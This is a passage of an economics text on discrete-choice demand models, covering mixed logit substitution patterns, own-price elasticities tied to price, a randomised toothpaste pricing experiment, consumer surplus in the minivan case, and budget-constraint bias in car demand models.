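Berry and colleagues applied mixed logit to the American car market, using sales, prices and characteristics for 2,217 models over twenty years. They had no records of who bought which car. They let people differ in their tastes for size, fuel economy, air conditioning and acceleration (measured by horsepower relative to weight). They also accounted for income, because price matters less to richer buyers, and took its distribution from a government survey.

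Where lost buyers are predicted to go depends mostly on how much each taste varies among buyers. A car with strong acceleration can sell well because everyone likes acceleration a little or because some people like it a lot. In the first case, the buyers who leave after a price rise care about acceleration no more than anyone else, so they switch to cars across the market. In the second, they are mostly enthusiasts, who switch to other fast cars. Berry and colleagues estimated a large spread in the taste for acceleration and an average taste statistically indistinguishable from zero.

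The table gives some of their estimates for 1990. Each figure is the percentage rise in a car's share when the price of the car at the top of the column goes up by $1,000, in 1983 dollars. In a plain logit, all the figures in a column would be identical.

| Car gaining share | Mazda 323 costs $1,000 more | Lexus LS400 costs $1,000 more |
|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet Cavalier | 0.754 | 0.003 |
| Nissan Sentra | 0.705 | 0.003 |
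| Honda Accord | 0.120 | 0.030 |
| Lincoln Town Car | 0.002 | 0.168 |
| BMW 735i | 0.000 | 0.336 |

As one would expect, the small, cheap Mazda competes with the Cavalier and the Sentra, while the Lexus competes mainly with other expensive cars. Raising the Mazda's price does not increase demand for the BMW.

The predicted share of lost buyers who would choose the outside option, buying no new car, changed even more. Under plain logit, it was about 90 percent for any given car. Under mixed logit, it was 27 percent for the Mazda and 10 percent for the BMW. Berry and colleagues thought the mixed logit figures were still a bit large, and suggested that the model needed a better treatment of the outside option.

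The 90 percent comes from the formula for diversion to the outside option, s(0)/(1 − s(k)), where s(0) is the share of households that buy nothing. In any one year, that share is about nine in ten. But it depends on the number of potential buyers, which nobody observes directly, so the analyst has to choose that number. In his work on cereal, Nevo assumed a potential market of one serving per person per day.

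In plain logit, the assumed market size directly affects the diversion ratios. If the analyst of the compact cars assumes twice as many potential buyers, the same sales figures give shares of 10, 10, 5 and 75 percent. Diversion from A to the outside option then rises from 62.5 to 83.3 percent, and diversion from A to B falls from 25 to 11.1 percent. Nevo advises checking whether the results are sensitive to this assumption.

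### Improving a product

A firm can also win buyers by improving its product, and the kind of improvement should affect which rivals lose them. *The Invariant Proportion of Substitution Property (IPS) of Discrete-Choice Models* (Steenburgh 2008) gives an example with three laptops. Laptop A is light and slow (3 pounds, 2.0 GHz), laptop C is heavy and fast (7 pounds, 3.4 GHz), and laptop B is halfway between them in both weight and speed. Making B lighter brings it closer to A, so B should draw a larger share of its new buyers from A than if it were made faster.

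Logit rules this out. If 70 percent of B's new buyers come from A when B becomes lighter, then 70 percent must also come from A when B becomes faster, because weight and speed affect choices only through B's systematic utility V(B). Dividing A's loss by B's gain cancels the attribute's effect on V(B), leaving only the effect of V(B) on the two shares, which is the same for either improvement.

Steenburgh proved that the result holds whenever each product's systematic utility depends only on its own attributes and the shares depend on attributes only through these utilities. Nested logit meets both conditions, and so does the model with correlated normal shocks that Wise and Hausman favored. These models were meant to account for similarity between products, but the analyst fixes or estimates the correlation between B and A once, and it stays the same however much B changes.

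Averaging over people hides the problem without removing it. Steenburgh imagines salespeople, who choose laptop A over laptop C 70 percent of the time, and scientists, who do so 30 percent of the time. Salespeople respond twice as strongly as scientists to a lighter laptop, and scientists respond twice as strongly as salespeople to a faster one. If laptop B becomes lighter, it gains 20 buyers among salespeople and 10 among scientists, and 14 + 3 = 17 of them come from A. If it becomes faster, it gains 10 and 20, and 7 + 6 = 13 come from A. The fraction coming from A is 57 percent in the first case and 43 percent in the second, which looks sensible, but it differs only because the mix of people who respond changes. Within each profession, the fraction is the same for both improvements, at 70 percent for salespeople and 30 percent for scientists.

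Firms want to know whether a marketing campaign attracts people who would otherwise have bought nothing or takes buyers from competitors. In any model with Steenburgh's property, the proportions of the two are the same whether the firm cuts its price, advertises or makes the product safer. An analyst therefore can't use such a model to find out whether a price cut or an advertising campaign would draw a larger share of its buyers from competitors.

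One way around this problem is to let each product's systematic utility depend on its rivals' attributes as well as its own, but Steenburgh warns that such a model may not be consistent with people maximizing any utility. Another is to make the random part of utility depend on the attributes, so that more similar products have more similar random parts. This can be mathematically equivalent to a mixed logit in which a person's tastes vary from one purchase to the next.

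*Substitution Patterns of the Random Coefficients Logit*, a later paper by Steenburgh and Ainslie, proves that ordinary mixed logit, in which each person's tastes stay fixed, still restricts individual behavior in ways that limit the substitution patterns an analyst can find. How much this matters depends on the product. In *Demand Estimation When Consumers' Preferences Vary over Time*, Zeyveld (2024) studied online grocery shoppers who could accept or reject the shop's substitute when an item they had ordered ran out. Under mixed logit, once the analyst knows a shopper's lasting tastes, knowing which item she first ordered does not help predict whether she will accept the substitute.

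Orders for bottled water fitted this prediction, but orders for flour did not. Someone who wants a particular flour for this week's recipe may want a different one next week, and her original order reveals which recipe she has in mind. A model with correlated shocks predicted shoppers' decisions about flour better than mixed logit did, including decisions Zeyveld had not used in the estimation. The two models did about equally well for water.

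### Assuming the wrong spread of tastes

Even when mixed logit is the right kind of model, the analyst may assume the wrong family of distributions for the tastes. *Scalable Nonparametric Demand Estimation in Differentiated Product Markets* (Monardo, 2026) simulates the consequences. People in the simulated markets chose among 50 products by a mixed logit, with price sensitivity that followed a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of people who care a great deal about price. Monardo then estimated several models on the resulting shares and compared them with the truth. The table gives averages over 100 simulated datasets of 500 markets each.

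| | Truth | Mixed logit, right distribution | Mixed logit, normal distribution | Plain logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-price elasticity | −2.29 | −2.29 | −2.26 | −2.31 |
| Cross-price elasticity, all rivals | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| Cross-price elasticity, five closest rivals | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| Diversion to the outside option | 44.6% | 44.6% | 54.6% | 81.8% |

Mixed logit with the wrong distribution understated the average cross-price elasticity by about a quarter and overpredicted how many lost buyers would leave the market, though it was still much better than plain logit. The errors were practically the same with 100 markets as with 500. Every model got the average own-price elasticity (the percentage change in a product's share when its own price rises by one percent) nearly right, so an analyst who checks only that figure could believe that the model is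 sound and still misjudge a merger.

The error depends on how the model is wrong. In another simulation, Monardo generated the shares from a demand system outside the logit family, and mixed logit's errors were fairly small. It estimated the average cross-price elasticity at 0.036, when the true value was 0.040, and diversion to the outside option at 59.2 percent, when the true value was 56.7 percent.

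Monardo's own method drops the assumptions about individual utility and fits a flexible relationship between shares, prices and characteristics. With the lognormal tastes, it estimated diversion to the outside option at 47.0 percent, close to the true value. But it did worse than mixed logit when tastes actually were normal, estimating 55.4 percent when the true value was 47.6.

Models with similar average elasticities can also make very different predictions about real markets. Monardo applied his method to American beer sales and compared it with a model that combines nested and mixed logit. The two gave similar average own-price and cross-price elasticities. But for a tax on imported beer equal to 10 percent of its price, his method predicted that domestic beer prices would rise by 6.92 percent, while the logit-based model predicted a rise of 1.53 percent. The tax is hypothetical, so sales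 data cannot show which prediction is more accurate.

### When a price rise hurts rivals too

Logit, nested logit and mixed logit normally predict that rivals gain buyers when a product becomes more expensive. In plain logit, the cross-price elasticity α × p(k) × s(k) is positive whenever people dislike higher prices. It is also positive in nested logit. In mixed logit, it is positive if everyone dislikes higher prices, because it is then an average of positive numbers. The data may determine the size of the predicted gain, but they cannot turn it into a loss.

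In *Demand Estimation for Rationally Inattentive Consumers*, Zhu (2026) estimated a model in which cross-price elasticities can have either sign. Its shoppers see the prices but don't know how well each product would suit them. Finding out more takes attention, so they decide how much to learn before they choose. A higher price makes a product less attractive compared with its rivals, which sends buyers to them as usual, but it also changes what is worth learning. If one tin of tuna becomes more expensive, some shoppers may decide that the tuna shelf is no longer worth studying, and may skip the other tins as well.

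Zhu fitted the model with inattentive shoppers and a plain logit to 234 weeks of sales of 20 canned tuna products at the supermarket chain Dominick's. The average own-price elasticities were close, at −0.53 and −0.49. The cross-price elasticities were all positive in logit, as they had to be, but 97.7 percent were negative in the model with inattentive shoppers.

For every 100 buyers that a product lost, logit predicted that 94 would move to the outside option, which here means buying a tuna product other than the 20 in the model, or none. Zhu's inattention model predicted that 139 would, because the other 19 products would together lose 39 buyers as well. A retailer who relied on logit would expect those 19 products to recover a little of the lost sales, while Zhu's model predicts that they would add to the loss.

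This is better evidence of what a reasonable model can imply than of how tuna shoppers behave. Zhu assumed the cost of attention and the shoppers' initial beliefs instead of estimating them, and inferred the negative effects from the fitted model. The broad pattern held when Zhu changed these assumptions and the set of weeks and products. The results for particular pairs of products were less stable, and some changed sign when Zhu changed the sample or the number of random draws. Even the average own-price elasticity moved from −0.53 to −1.48 when Zhu re-estimated the model on 107 of the weeks.

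## Own-price elasticities: price sensitivity fixed by the price tag

A firm considering a price increase needs to know how many customers it would lose, and the own-price elasticity measures this. Economists also use the elasticity to infer what a product costs to make, since firms rarely publish this. They assume that the firm maximizes profit and calculate the cost from the price and the elasticity.

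In plain logit, the steps behind the cross-price formula also gave the share that product j itself loses when its price rises by a small amount d, which is α × s(j) × (1 − s(j)) × d. Dividing this by s(j) and setting d to one percent of the price gives the own-price elasticity:

−α × p(j) × (1 − s(j))

When there are many products, most shares are small, so the last factor is close to one and the elasticity is close to −α × p(j). The analyst estimates α from data, but if one product costs twice as much as another, its elasticity will be about twice as large whatever the data are.

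In plain logit, a product's own-price elasticity depends on its price and market share, but on none of its other features. Goldszmidt, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026), in *Price Elasticities in Logit Demand Models*, imagine two brands of raisin bran and a box of Lucky Charms, all with the same price and small shares. A buyer of one raisin bran can easily switch to the other, so one would expect either brand to lose more customers after a price rise than Lucky Charms would, but plain logit gives all three the same elasticity.

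### The same markup on a cheap car and an expensive one

Suppose α is 0.1 per thousand dollars, and two cars each have a very small share. The elasticity of a $20,000 car is then −0.1 × 20 = −2, and that of an $80,000 car is −8. With a one percent price rise, the cheap car would lose 2 percent of its buyers and the expensive one 8 percent.

These elasticities determine the markups. Suppose each firm sells one model, which costs c to make, and sets the most profitable price given its rivals' prices.

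1. If the firm raises its price by d, it earns d more on each car it still sells, a gain of s × d.
2. It also loses α × s × (1 − s) × d sales, each of which would have earned p − c.
3. At the most profitable price the gain equals the loss, so p − c = 1 / (α × (1 − s)).

When each car's share is small, the markup p − c is about 1/0.1, or $10,000, for both cars. The analyst would conclude that the cheap car costs $10,000 to make and the expensive one $70,000, so the markup is 50 percent of the price for the first and 12.5 percent for the second. These conclusions all come from the formula and the single number α. If the maker of the expensive car earned $25,000 on each sale, the model could match that markup only by also assigning $25,000 to the cheap car, which sells for $20,000.

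Nevo pointed out that cheaper brands can have higher percentage markups only if they cost less to make as a percentage of their price, which is not true of some products. He also noted that if utility depended on the logarithm of price instead of price, the elasticity would be roughly the same for every product. So the analyst's choice between p and log p determines whether expensive goods have more elastic demand in the model.

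Nested logit doesn't help with this. When a product has a small share even within its own group, its own-price elasticity is close to −α × p(j)/λ, which is still proportional to price.

When prices vary a lot, plain logit can produce an implausibly wide range of elasticities. Birchall, Mohapatra and Verboven (2024), in *Estimating Substitution Patterns and Demand Curvature in Discrete-Choice Models of Product Differentiation*, studied 73 breakfast cereals in Dutch supermarkets, with average prices from €1.06 to €14.01. Plain logit gave elasticities from −0.49 to −6.50, a thirteenfold range that matches the range of prices. When they estimated a separate elasticity for each cereal from its own sales and prices, they found no clear relationship with price. They warn that these estimates ignore the prices of rival cereals, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

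### Why varied tastes do not break the link

Mixed logit can avoid this problem in principle. As Nevo argued, if the people who buy Kellogg's Corn Flakes are especially price-sensitive, a mixed logit can give Corn Flakes a high elasticity despite their low price. But Goldszmidt and colleagues show that this hardly happens in the most common versions of the model, because price alone nearly determines how sensitive a product's buyers are.

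If everyone's probability of buying product j is small, a mixed logit's elasticity is approximately minus the price times the average of the individual price sensitivities α(i), where each person counts in proportion to her probability of buying j. This is the average price sensitivity of the product's buyers. It depends on very little:

1. Person i's probability of buying j is her probability of buying nothing, times exp(q(j) + b(i)·x(j) − α(i) × p(j)). Here q(j) is whatever everyone values equally in the product, x(j) lists the characteristics on which tastes differ, and b(i) lists her tastes for them.
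2. The term q(j) multiplies everyone's probability by the same number, so it cancels from the average.
3. Suppose most people buy nothing, so that everyone's probability of doing so is close to one. Each person then counts in proportion to exp(b(i)·x(j)) × exp(−α(i) × p(j)).
4. If b(i) and α(i) are independent, the first of these factors is unrelated to price sensitivity and also cancels. What remains is the average of α(i) weighted by exp(−α(i) × p(j)), which depends only on the price.

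People who love sweet cereal are more likely to buy a sweet one. But if that taste is unrelated to price sensitivity, the buyers of a sweet cereal are as price-sensitive as the buyers of any other cereal at the same price.

The curve takes a simple form when price sensitivity follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. Weighting a normal distribution by exp(−αp) leaves it normal and lowers its mean to m − v × p, because less price-sensitive people are more likely to buy expensive products. The elasticity is then

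−m × p + v × p²

This is a quadratic function of the product's own price. At low prices the first term dominates, and demand becomes more elastic as the price rises. At high prices the second term increasingly offsets the first, and demand becomes less elastic again.

The table extends the car example. In the plain logit, α is 0.1 for everyone. In the mixed logit, α has the same average and a variance of 0.0005 (a standard deviation of about 0.022), and tastes for everything else are independent.

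| Price of car | Plain logit: elasticity | Plain logit: markup | Mixed logit: elasticity | Mixed logit: markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | −2 | $10,000 (50%) | −1.8 | $11,100 (56%) |
| $50,000 | −5 | $10,000 (20%) | −3.75 | $13,300 (27%) |
| $80,000 | −8 | $10,000 (12.5%) | −4.8 | $16,700 (21%) |
| $100,000 | −10 | $10,000 (10%) | −5 | $20,000 (20%) |
| $140,000 | −14 | $10,000 (7%) | −4.2 | $33,300 (24%) |

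The mixed logit's elasticities are more believable than −14, and its markups are no longer equal in dollars. But as a percentage of price, the markups are high for cheap and expensive cars and lower for those in between. Two cars with the same price still have the same markup, even if one has a dozen close rivals and the other has none.

Birchall and colleagues found this U-shape in their cereal data. When they let price sensitivity vary, the estimated elasticity went from about −1 for the cheapest cereal to almost −3 at around €6, then back to about −1.2 for the most expensive. They doubted that demand follows such a pattern. When they also let the data determine how price enters utility, somewhere between p and log p, the U-shape nearly disappeared. Elasticities were about −2.3 for the cheapest cereals and −2.5 from around €4 upwards.

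The shape of the curve also affects pass-through, which is how much a firm raises its price when its cost rises by one dollar. If rivals don't react, pass-through is about one dollar for every product in plain logit. In a mixed logit with independent tastes, it is more than one dollar and normally increases with price if the distribution of price sensitivity is not too skewed. In the car example, a $1,000 increase in cost would raise the price of the $20,000 car by about $1,070 and that of the $100,000 car by $1,250. When an economist uses such a model to predict the effect of a tax or tariff, the model's assumptions therefore determine much of the result.

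Miravete, Seim and Thurk, in *Elasticity and Curvature of Discrete Choice Demand Models*, also find that logit restricts pass-through, and recommend letting people differ in their response to price and in their tastes for other characteristics. Going by the derivation above, own-price elasticities remain tied to price even in such models, unless people's response to price is correlated with their other tastes.

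### Four applications

The derivation relies on approximations, because purchase probabilities are above zero and differ between people. Goldszmidt and colleagues therefore computed exact elasticities for four models that other economists had specified, and compared them with a function of price alone.

The first model covers the American car market, using the same data as the 1995 study by Berry and colleagues. The second covers new cars in four Chinese cities from 2008 to 2012. The third simulates a market designed to resemble French car sales, and the fourth uses an artificial cereal dataset, modeled on Nevo's work, that economists often use to test methods. The first two columns of figures give the error from using price alone, as a percentage of the exact elasticity. The last column shows how well a quadratic curve fits the exact elasticities in the median market.

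| Application | Median error | Error at the 90th percentile | R² of quadratic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cars | 2.1% | 11.6% | 0.93 |
| Chinese cars | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.997 |
| French cars (simulated) | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.998 |
| Cereals (artificial) | 6.4% | 14.7% | 0.60 |

A car's price alone was enough to predict its estimated elasticity almost perfectly. The cereals fit less well, partly because the cereal model includes some correlation between tastes, but the quadratic curve was still off by only about 7 percent on average. The Chinese model uses the logarithm of price, so its curve is a function of log price.

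The American cars are an exception to the U-shape. In that model, price sensitivity is inversely proportional to income, so its distribution is highly skewed, with a few very price-sensitive people. As price rises, these people drop out first, and then the average sensitivity of the remaining buyers falls more and more slowly. Elasticities can then keep growing with price, and the fitted curve can bend the other way. The elasticities are still very nearly a function of price.

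Mixed logit does better with cross-price elasticities, but errors in own-price elasticities can carry over to diversion ratios, which depend on both.

### How common the problem is

Goldszmidt and colleagues surveyed 25 papers that estimated logit-type demand models and were published in five leading economics journals between 2018 and 2026. In their main results, five of the papers let no tastes vary, two let tastes vary but not price sensitivity, four let only price sensitivity vary, and six let price sensitivity and other tastes vary independently. In all 17 of these papers, own-price elasticities should be close to a function of price wherever purchase probabilities are small. Purchase probabilities are probably small in most of these papers, though a few studied markets with only a handful of products.

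In seven more papers, the correlation came indirectly from demographic data. For example, if a model lets income affect both price sensitivity and the taste for large cars, the two become correlated. Only one of the seven papers discussed this. The analysts had included income and similar variables for other reasons, and more flexible own-price elasticities were an unintended benefit.

Only one paper, a study of cable television by Crawford, Shcherbakov and Shum, estimated the correlation freely. It used just two characteristics, price and quality. With more characteristics, the number of correlations grows quickly and estimation becomes difficult.

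### When the approximation fails

The main way to give equally priced products different own-price elasticities is to let price sensitivity be correlated with other tastes. Suppose two cereals both cost $1, and one goes soft in milk while the other stays crisp. Half of all people have a price sensitivity of 1 per dollar and half have 2. Half like soft cereal and half like crisp cereal, and liking a cereal's texture makes a person four times as likely to buy it. All purchase probabilities are tiny. If texture preference and price sensitivity are independent, both cereals have an elasticity of −1.27. If everyone who likes soft cereal has the low price sensitivity and everyone who likes crisp cereal has the high one, the soft cereal's elasticity is −1.08 and the crisp cereal's is −1.60, because the soft cereal's buyers are less price-sensitive on average.

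Goldszmidt and colleagues tried this with the artificial cereal data by varying the correlation between price sensitivity and the taste for soft cereal. A single curve fitted all the elasticities well at a correlation of zero, less well at 0.4 and badly at 0.8. But even at 0.8, the elasticities for soft cereals lay close to one curve and those for crisp cereals to another. The correlation in the original estimates was only 0.09, so allowing for correlation makes little difference unless the data contain a strong one.

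The approximation is also worse for products that people are fairly likely to buy. In one of the cereal markets, the two products furthest from the curve had shares of 16 and 10 percent. A product with a small overall share could have the same problem if a few devoted customers almost always bought it, but Goldszmidt and colleagues found no sign of this in the four applications.

Quadrupling the variance in people's price sensitivity in the version with independent tastes also raised the median error from 4.9 to 14.3 percent, mainly because the normal distribution then included many people who prefer higher prices. With a lognormal distribution, which rules such people out, the error was only 4.4 percent.

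None of this makes the resulting elasticities correct. It only means that they depend on something besides price.

### The toothpaste experiment

Checking the models' elasticities requires estimates that do not rely on logit. These are hard to get from ordinary sales data, because shops often change prices for reasons that also affect demand. A large American retailer solved this problem by setting prices at random.

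The test ran for nine weeks in late 2022 in 4,512 stores, which the retailer had divided into 2,236 clusters. Stores in the same cluster had the same prices. For most products, the retailer randomly assigned a third of the clusters to a low price, a third to a middle price and a third to a high price. Adjacent prices differed by at most about 15 percent. Flavors of the same brand and size always changed price together. Customers did not know about the experiment.

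For each of the 167 toothpastes in the test, Goldszmidt and colleagues estimated how its share, relative to the outside option, responded to the randomly assigned prices. This method needs no assumption about taste shocks or the distribution of tastes. None of the estimated elasticities was more negative than −3.5, and a few were indistinguishable from zero. Most of the estimates were quite precise.

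They then fitted five logit models to data from the same experiment, again using the random prices for estimation. The first was a plain logit. The second let price sensitivity vary. The third added independent tastes for five characteristics: each of the two largest brands, peroxide, gel and travel size. The fourth also let tastes depend on income, and the fifth dropped income and let price sensitivity be correlated with each of the other tastes. For each model, they calculated what the experimental estimate for each toothpaste would be if the model were correct.

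The first column of the table shows how closely the model's own-price elasticities followed a quadratic function of price. The second shows how much of the variation in the model's predictions the experimental estimates explained. The third gives the percentage of toothpastes for which the model's prediction differed from the experimental estimate by a statistically significant amount at the 5 percent level.

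| Model | R² with own price | R² with experimental estimates | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | – | – | 68% |
| Varying price sensitivity | 0.999 | 0.045 | 56% |
| Independent tastes | 0.810 | 0.000 | 46% |
| Independent tastes plus income | – | – | 41% |
| Correlated tastes | 0.151 | 0.119 | 31% |

The model with independent tastes, the kind six of the surveyed papers used, could not predict at all which toothpastes had more elastic demand. Adding income changed little, because income had almost no effect on price sensitivity and so created hardly any correlation.

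The model with correlated tastes did break the link between elasticity and price, as the theory predicts. More surprisingly, its elasticities were still barely related to the experimental ones. Toothpastes with similar prices differed in ways that the model could not reproduce.

Errors in the experimental estimates would lower the R² even for a correct model, but they do not explain the significant differences, because the tests allow for them. If the models were correct, about 5 percent of the toothpastes should show a significant difference. Under the most cautious version of the test, 18 percent showed one in the model with correlated tastes, and a joint test across all the toothpastes rejected every model. The decline from 68 to 31 percent may overstate the improvement, since the richer models' estimates were also less precise, which makes differences harder to detect.

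Some stores did not charge the price the retailer assigned, but this is unlikely to explain the differences either. For the typical toothpaste, 90 percent of stores charged exactly the assigned price. Among the toothpastes with the best compliance, significant differences were more common, at 38 percent for the model with correlated tastes.

The experiment covers one type of product at one retailer. Its five yes-or-no characteristics may miss much of what people care about in a toothpaste, so a model with more characteristics might do better. But even with thousands of stores and random prices, which is much more data than most analysts have, Goldszmidt and colleagues could not estimate a model with every possible correlation, or one that combined income effects with correlated tastes.

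They advise allowing price sensitivity to be correlated with other tastes, either by estimating the correlation directly or by letting the same demographic variables affect both. The second option is usually easier. They also recommend checking any fitted model by computing how closely its elasticities follow a function of price alone. This check requires only the estimated parameters and the original data, so economists could apply it to models they have already published.

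## Expensive goods: demand that never reaches zero

The toothpaste experiment covered only a narrow range of prices, but some questions depend on demand at much higher prices. Withdrawing a product affects its buyers the same way as raising its price until nobody buys it. Working out what the product is worth to them therefore requires the whole demand curve above the current price, and in the Luce family that curve never reaches zero.

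### Why some buyers always remain

Bajari and Benkard (2003), in *Discrete Choice Models as Structural Models of Demand*, proved this for a wide class of models that includes logit, nested logit, mixed logit and the model with normal shocks. The result comes from a taste shock with no upper limit. Take one person and one product j:

1. However high the price, the product's systematic utility V(j) is a finite number. So is M, the highest systematic utility among the other options.
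2. There is some chance that the person's shocks for all the other options are zero or lower. In that case she buys j whenever her shock for it is greater than M − V(j).
3. A higher price lowers V(j) and so raises this hurdle. But the hurdle stays finite, and a shock with no upper limit has a positive probability of clearing any finite hurdle.
4. Market demand is an average over people, so it is positive too.

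Step 1 also needs an assumption about money. In plain logit, price enters utility as −αp, which is finite even when the price is higher than the person's income. Other models limit each person's spending to their income but assume that incomes have no upper limit, so somebody can always pay.

This is a problem because markets are large and the extreme-value distribution has a thick upper tail, so the remaining demand is not negligible. In a country with 100 million households, the highest shock for a given product is typically about 19. With a price sensitivity of 0.1 per thousand dollars, as in the car example, that shock is worth $190,000. If the shocks were normal, with the same mean and standard deviation, the highest would be about 8, worth $80,000.

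The proof also applies to a product that is worse than a rival and costs more. Suppose the shops in the bike example sell the $500 city bike, with V = 1, and an inferior bike that scores one point less and costs $700, with V = −2. Logit gives the inferior bike 3.5 percent of the market. In a pure characteristics model, its share is zero if the city bike has more of every characteristic that people value.

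Shops do sometimes sell an inferior product at a higher price, because some buyers don't know about the better offer. Bajari and Benkard accept that a taste shock may be a good way to represent this ignorance. But economists should then treat the shock differently when they calculate what buyers gain, since someone who overpaid for the inferior bike because she never saw the city bike didn't get any extra enjoyment from it.

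### What the tail adds to consumer surplus

Consumer surplus is the most each buyer would have paid minus what they paid, added up over all buyers. On a graph, it is the area under the demand curve and above the current price.

Suppose the utility of a product at price p is 2 − p plus a taste shock, and the outside option has V = 0. The logit share is exp(2 − p)/(1 + exp(2 − p)), and integrating this share over all prices above p gives a surplus of ln(1 + exp(2 − p)). The table compares this with a straight demand line that has the same share and slope at a price of 2.

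| Price | Logit share | Straight-line share | Logit surplus | Straight-line surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 26.9% | 25% | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 11.9% | 0% | 0.13 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.8% | 0% | 0.02 | 0 |

At a price of 2, the logit surplus is 39 percent larger than the straight line's. About 18 percent of the logit surplus comes from prices above 4, where the straight line predicts no buyers. The two curves are almost identical near the current price. At 2.2, both give a share of 45.0 percent, so an analyst with data only for prices between 1.8 and 2.2 could not tell them apart.

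The average gain per buyer is the surplus divided by the share. In the logit, it is 1.39 at a price of 2, 1.06 at a price of 4 and 1.01 at a price of 6. It never falls below 1, so however high the price, the remaining buyers would be willing to pay, on average, at least one unit more. With a price sensitivity of α, this lower limit is 1/α. With the straight-line demand curve, the average gain falls to zero as the price approaches 4.

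### The minivan

*Quantifying the Benefits of New Products* (Petrin, 2002) gives the best-known example of this problem in a real market. Chrysler introduced the minivan in 1984 and sold 170,000 in the first year, at an average price of $8,722 in 1982–84 dollars. Petrin estimated how much money each buyer would have needed to be equally well off if minivans had not existed.

He did this with four models. The first two were plain logits. The first ignored that better cars tend to cost more for reasons the data do not record, and the second corrected for this. The third was a mixed logit, and the fourth was a mixed logit that also had to match survey data on buyers, such as the average family size of people who bought minivans. The last two rows of the table divide the average gain into the part from the taste shock and the part from everything else in utility, both compared with the buyer's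 second choice.

| | Plain logit | Plain logit, corrected | Mixed logit | Mixed logit with survey data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain per buyer | $13,652 | $7,414 | $3,171 | $1,247 |
| Median gain | $9,573 | $5,130 | $1,217 | $783 |
| Part from the taste shock | $95,121 | $51,663 | $3,991 | $396 |
| Part from the rest of utility | −$81,469 | −$44,249 | −$820 | $851 |

In the corrected logit, the average buyer would have paid $7,414 more than the price, and one buyer in ten would have needed at least $20,000 in compensation. Very few households bought a minivan in 1984, so its systematic utility in the model has to be very low, and only households with exceptionally large shocks buy one. According to the model, these buyers dislike almost everything measurable about the vehicle but have an idiosyncratic taste for it worth more than $50,000.

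The $7,414 figure for minivans mostly reflects the price coefficient, α. In a plain logit, the average gain to the buyers of any product with a small share is close to 1/α. Petrin's corrected estimate of α was 0.13 per thousand dollars, which gives about $7,700. The model would have produced nearly the same average gain for a slightly restyled sedan.

Mixed logit reduced the extreme valuations without removing them. The average gain was still more than twice the median because a minority of buyers had very high valuations, and Bajari and Benkard note that several percent would still have paid over $20,000. The taste shock still accounted for more than 100% of the average gain. This model also implied that minivan buyers had an average income of about $99,000, compared with about $39,000 in the survey. Once Petrin required the model to match the survey data, most of the gain came from the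 minivan's characteristics and people's tastes for them.

For the 170,000 buyers in the first year, the total gain is about $1.26 billion under the corrected logit and $212 million under the last model. Nobody can observe the true gain, so the case against the higher figure rests on plausibility. Petrin argues that if buyers would have paid $16,136 on average, Chrysler's price makes little sense. The corrected logit also implies a markup of about $7,500 on every vehicle, which would leave roughly $1,200 for the cost of building a minivan.

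### Prices that nobody has seen

A defender of logit could reply that minivans never sold for $20,000 in 1984, and that analysts rarely observe prices so far above the usual range. Any estimate of the surplus therefore has to assume a shape for the rest of the demand curve, and on this view logit's is as good as another.

Bajari and Benkard answer that other products limit what people would pay. If a rival has more of every characteristic and costs $600, nobody who knows about the rival should pay more than $600 for the inferior product, whether or not it has ever sold at that price. This argument doesn't apply to a product that is the best in some respect, as the minivan may have been for families who wanted space. It also holds only if the analyst's list of characteristics is complete. People who care about something not on the list, such as a brand's reputation, may reasonably pay more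 for a product that is worse on every listed characteristic.

Their second answer is that even if the data contain no information about very high prices, a curve that never reaches zero is a poor default for measuring surplus. They cite the economist Jerry Hausman, who preferred linear and quadratic approximations for this reason.

I think both answers have some merit, but linear demand is an assumption too. *Robust Bounds for Welfare Analysis* (Kang and Vasserman, 2022) shows that common demand curves, such as linear and exponential, each give either the highest or the lowest surplus of all the curves in some broad family. Logit demand for a product with a small share is very nearly exponential, so it is not a neutral choice.

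A later version, *Robustness Measures for Welfare Analysis* (Kang and Vasserman, 2025), calculates how far the true demand curve would have to depart from the assumed shape to overturn a conclusion. Whether the minivan was worth developing, for example, hardly depends on the tail. Petrin's last model, which gave buyers the smallest gains, still put the total benefit of minivans over five years at $2.9 billion, and Chrysler reportedly spent $700 million on developing its version. But the size of the gain, which matters for a cost-of-living index, depends heavily on the tail.

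### Buyers who cannot afford the product

The models can also predict sales to people who cannot afford the product. *Omitted budget constraint bias in discrete-choice demand models* (Pesendorfer, Schiraldi and Silva-Junior, 2023) traces this problem to a convenient approximation. In the 1995 car study by Berry and colleagues, utility depended on the logarithm of income minus price, which falls without limit as the price approaches a person's income. Many later studies replaced this term with −αp/y, where p is price and y is income, which remains finite even when a car costs more than the household earns in a year.

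The analyst fits such a model to observed sales, so it doesn't necessarily overestimate demand for expensive goods. If the model allows poor households to buy a car they can't afford, the estimate of α has to rise to bring predicted sales down to the actual level. Pesendorfer and colleagues give two examples in which this happens, with opposite effects on the elasticity. In both, the utility of buying is a shock minus αp/y, the true α is 4, and the shock is spread evenly between 0 and 10 to keep the arithmetic simple.

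In the first example, half the population has an income of 10 and half has an income of 4. At a price of 5, the poorer half cannot afford the product and 80 percent of the richer half buy it, so 40 percent of the population does. An analyst who ignores the budget constraint can match this figure only by raising α to almost 7. The fitted model then predicts that 66 percent of the rich and 14 percent of the poor buy. Its own-price elasticity is −1.5, while the true elasticity is −0.25. The true elasticity is small because the rich respond little to price and nobody's income is close enough to 5 for a small price rise to make the product unaffordable for any buyer.

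In the second example, incomes are spread evenly between 1 and 10, and the price is 6. About 30 percent of people buy. Ignoring the budget constraint raises the estimate of α to 5.9, but now the fitted elasticity is too small, at −1.33 instead of −1.74. Among people with incomes just above 6, 60 percent buy. When the price rises by one percent, some of them can no longer afford the product, which accounts for about 1.3 of the 1.74 percent fall in sales. The model without a budget constraint omits this effect.

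So the model tends to overestimate the elasticity of demand when few people have incomes close to the price, and can underestimate it when many do.

Pesendorfer and colleagues then estimated mixed logit models of car sales in Belgium, France and Germany from 1990 to 1999, with and without a budget constraint that stops a household from buying a car that costs more than its annual disposable income. In 1990, the poorest 5 percent of households could afford only about half of the models on sale. Leaving out the constraint raised the estimated price coefficient by 11 to 24 percent, depending on the country and the assumed size of the market. The table gives own-price elasticities for three cars in each country, with an outside option share of about 80 percent.

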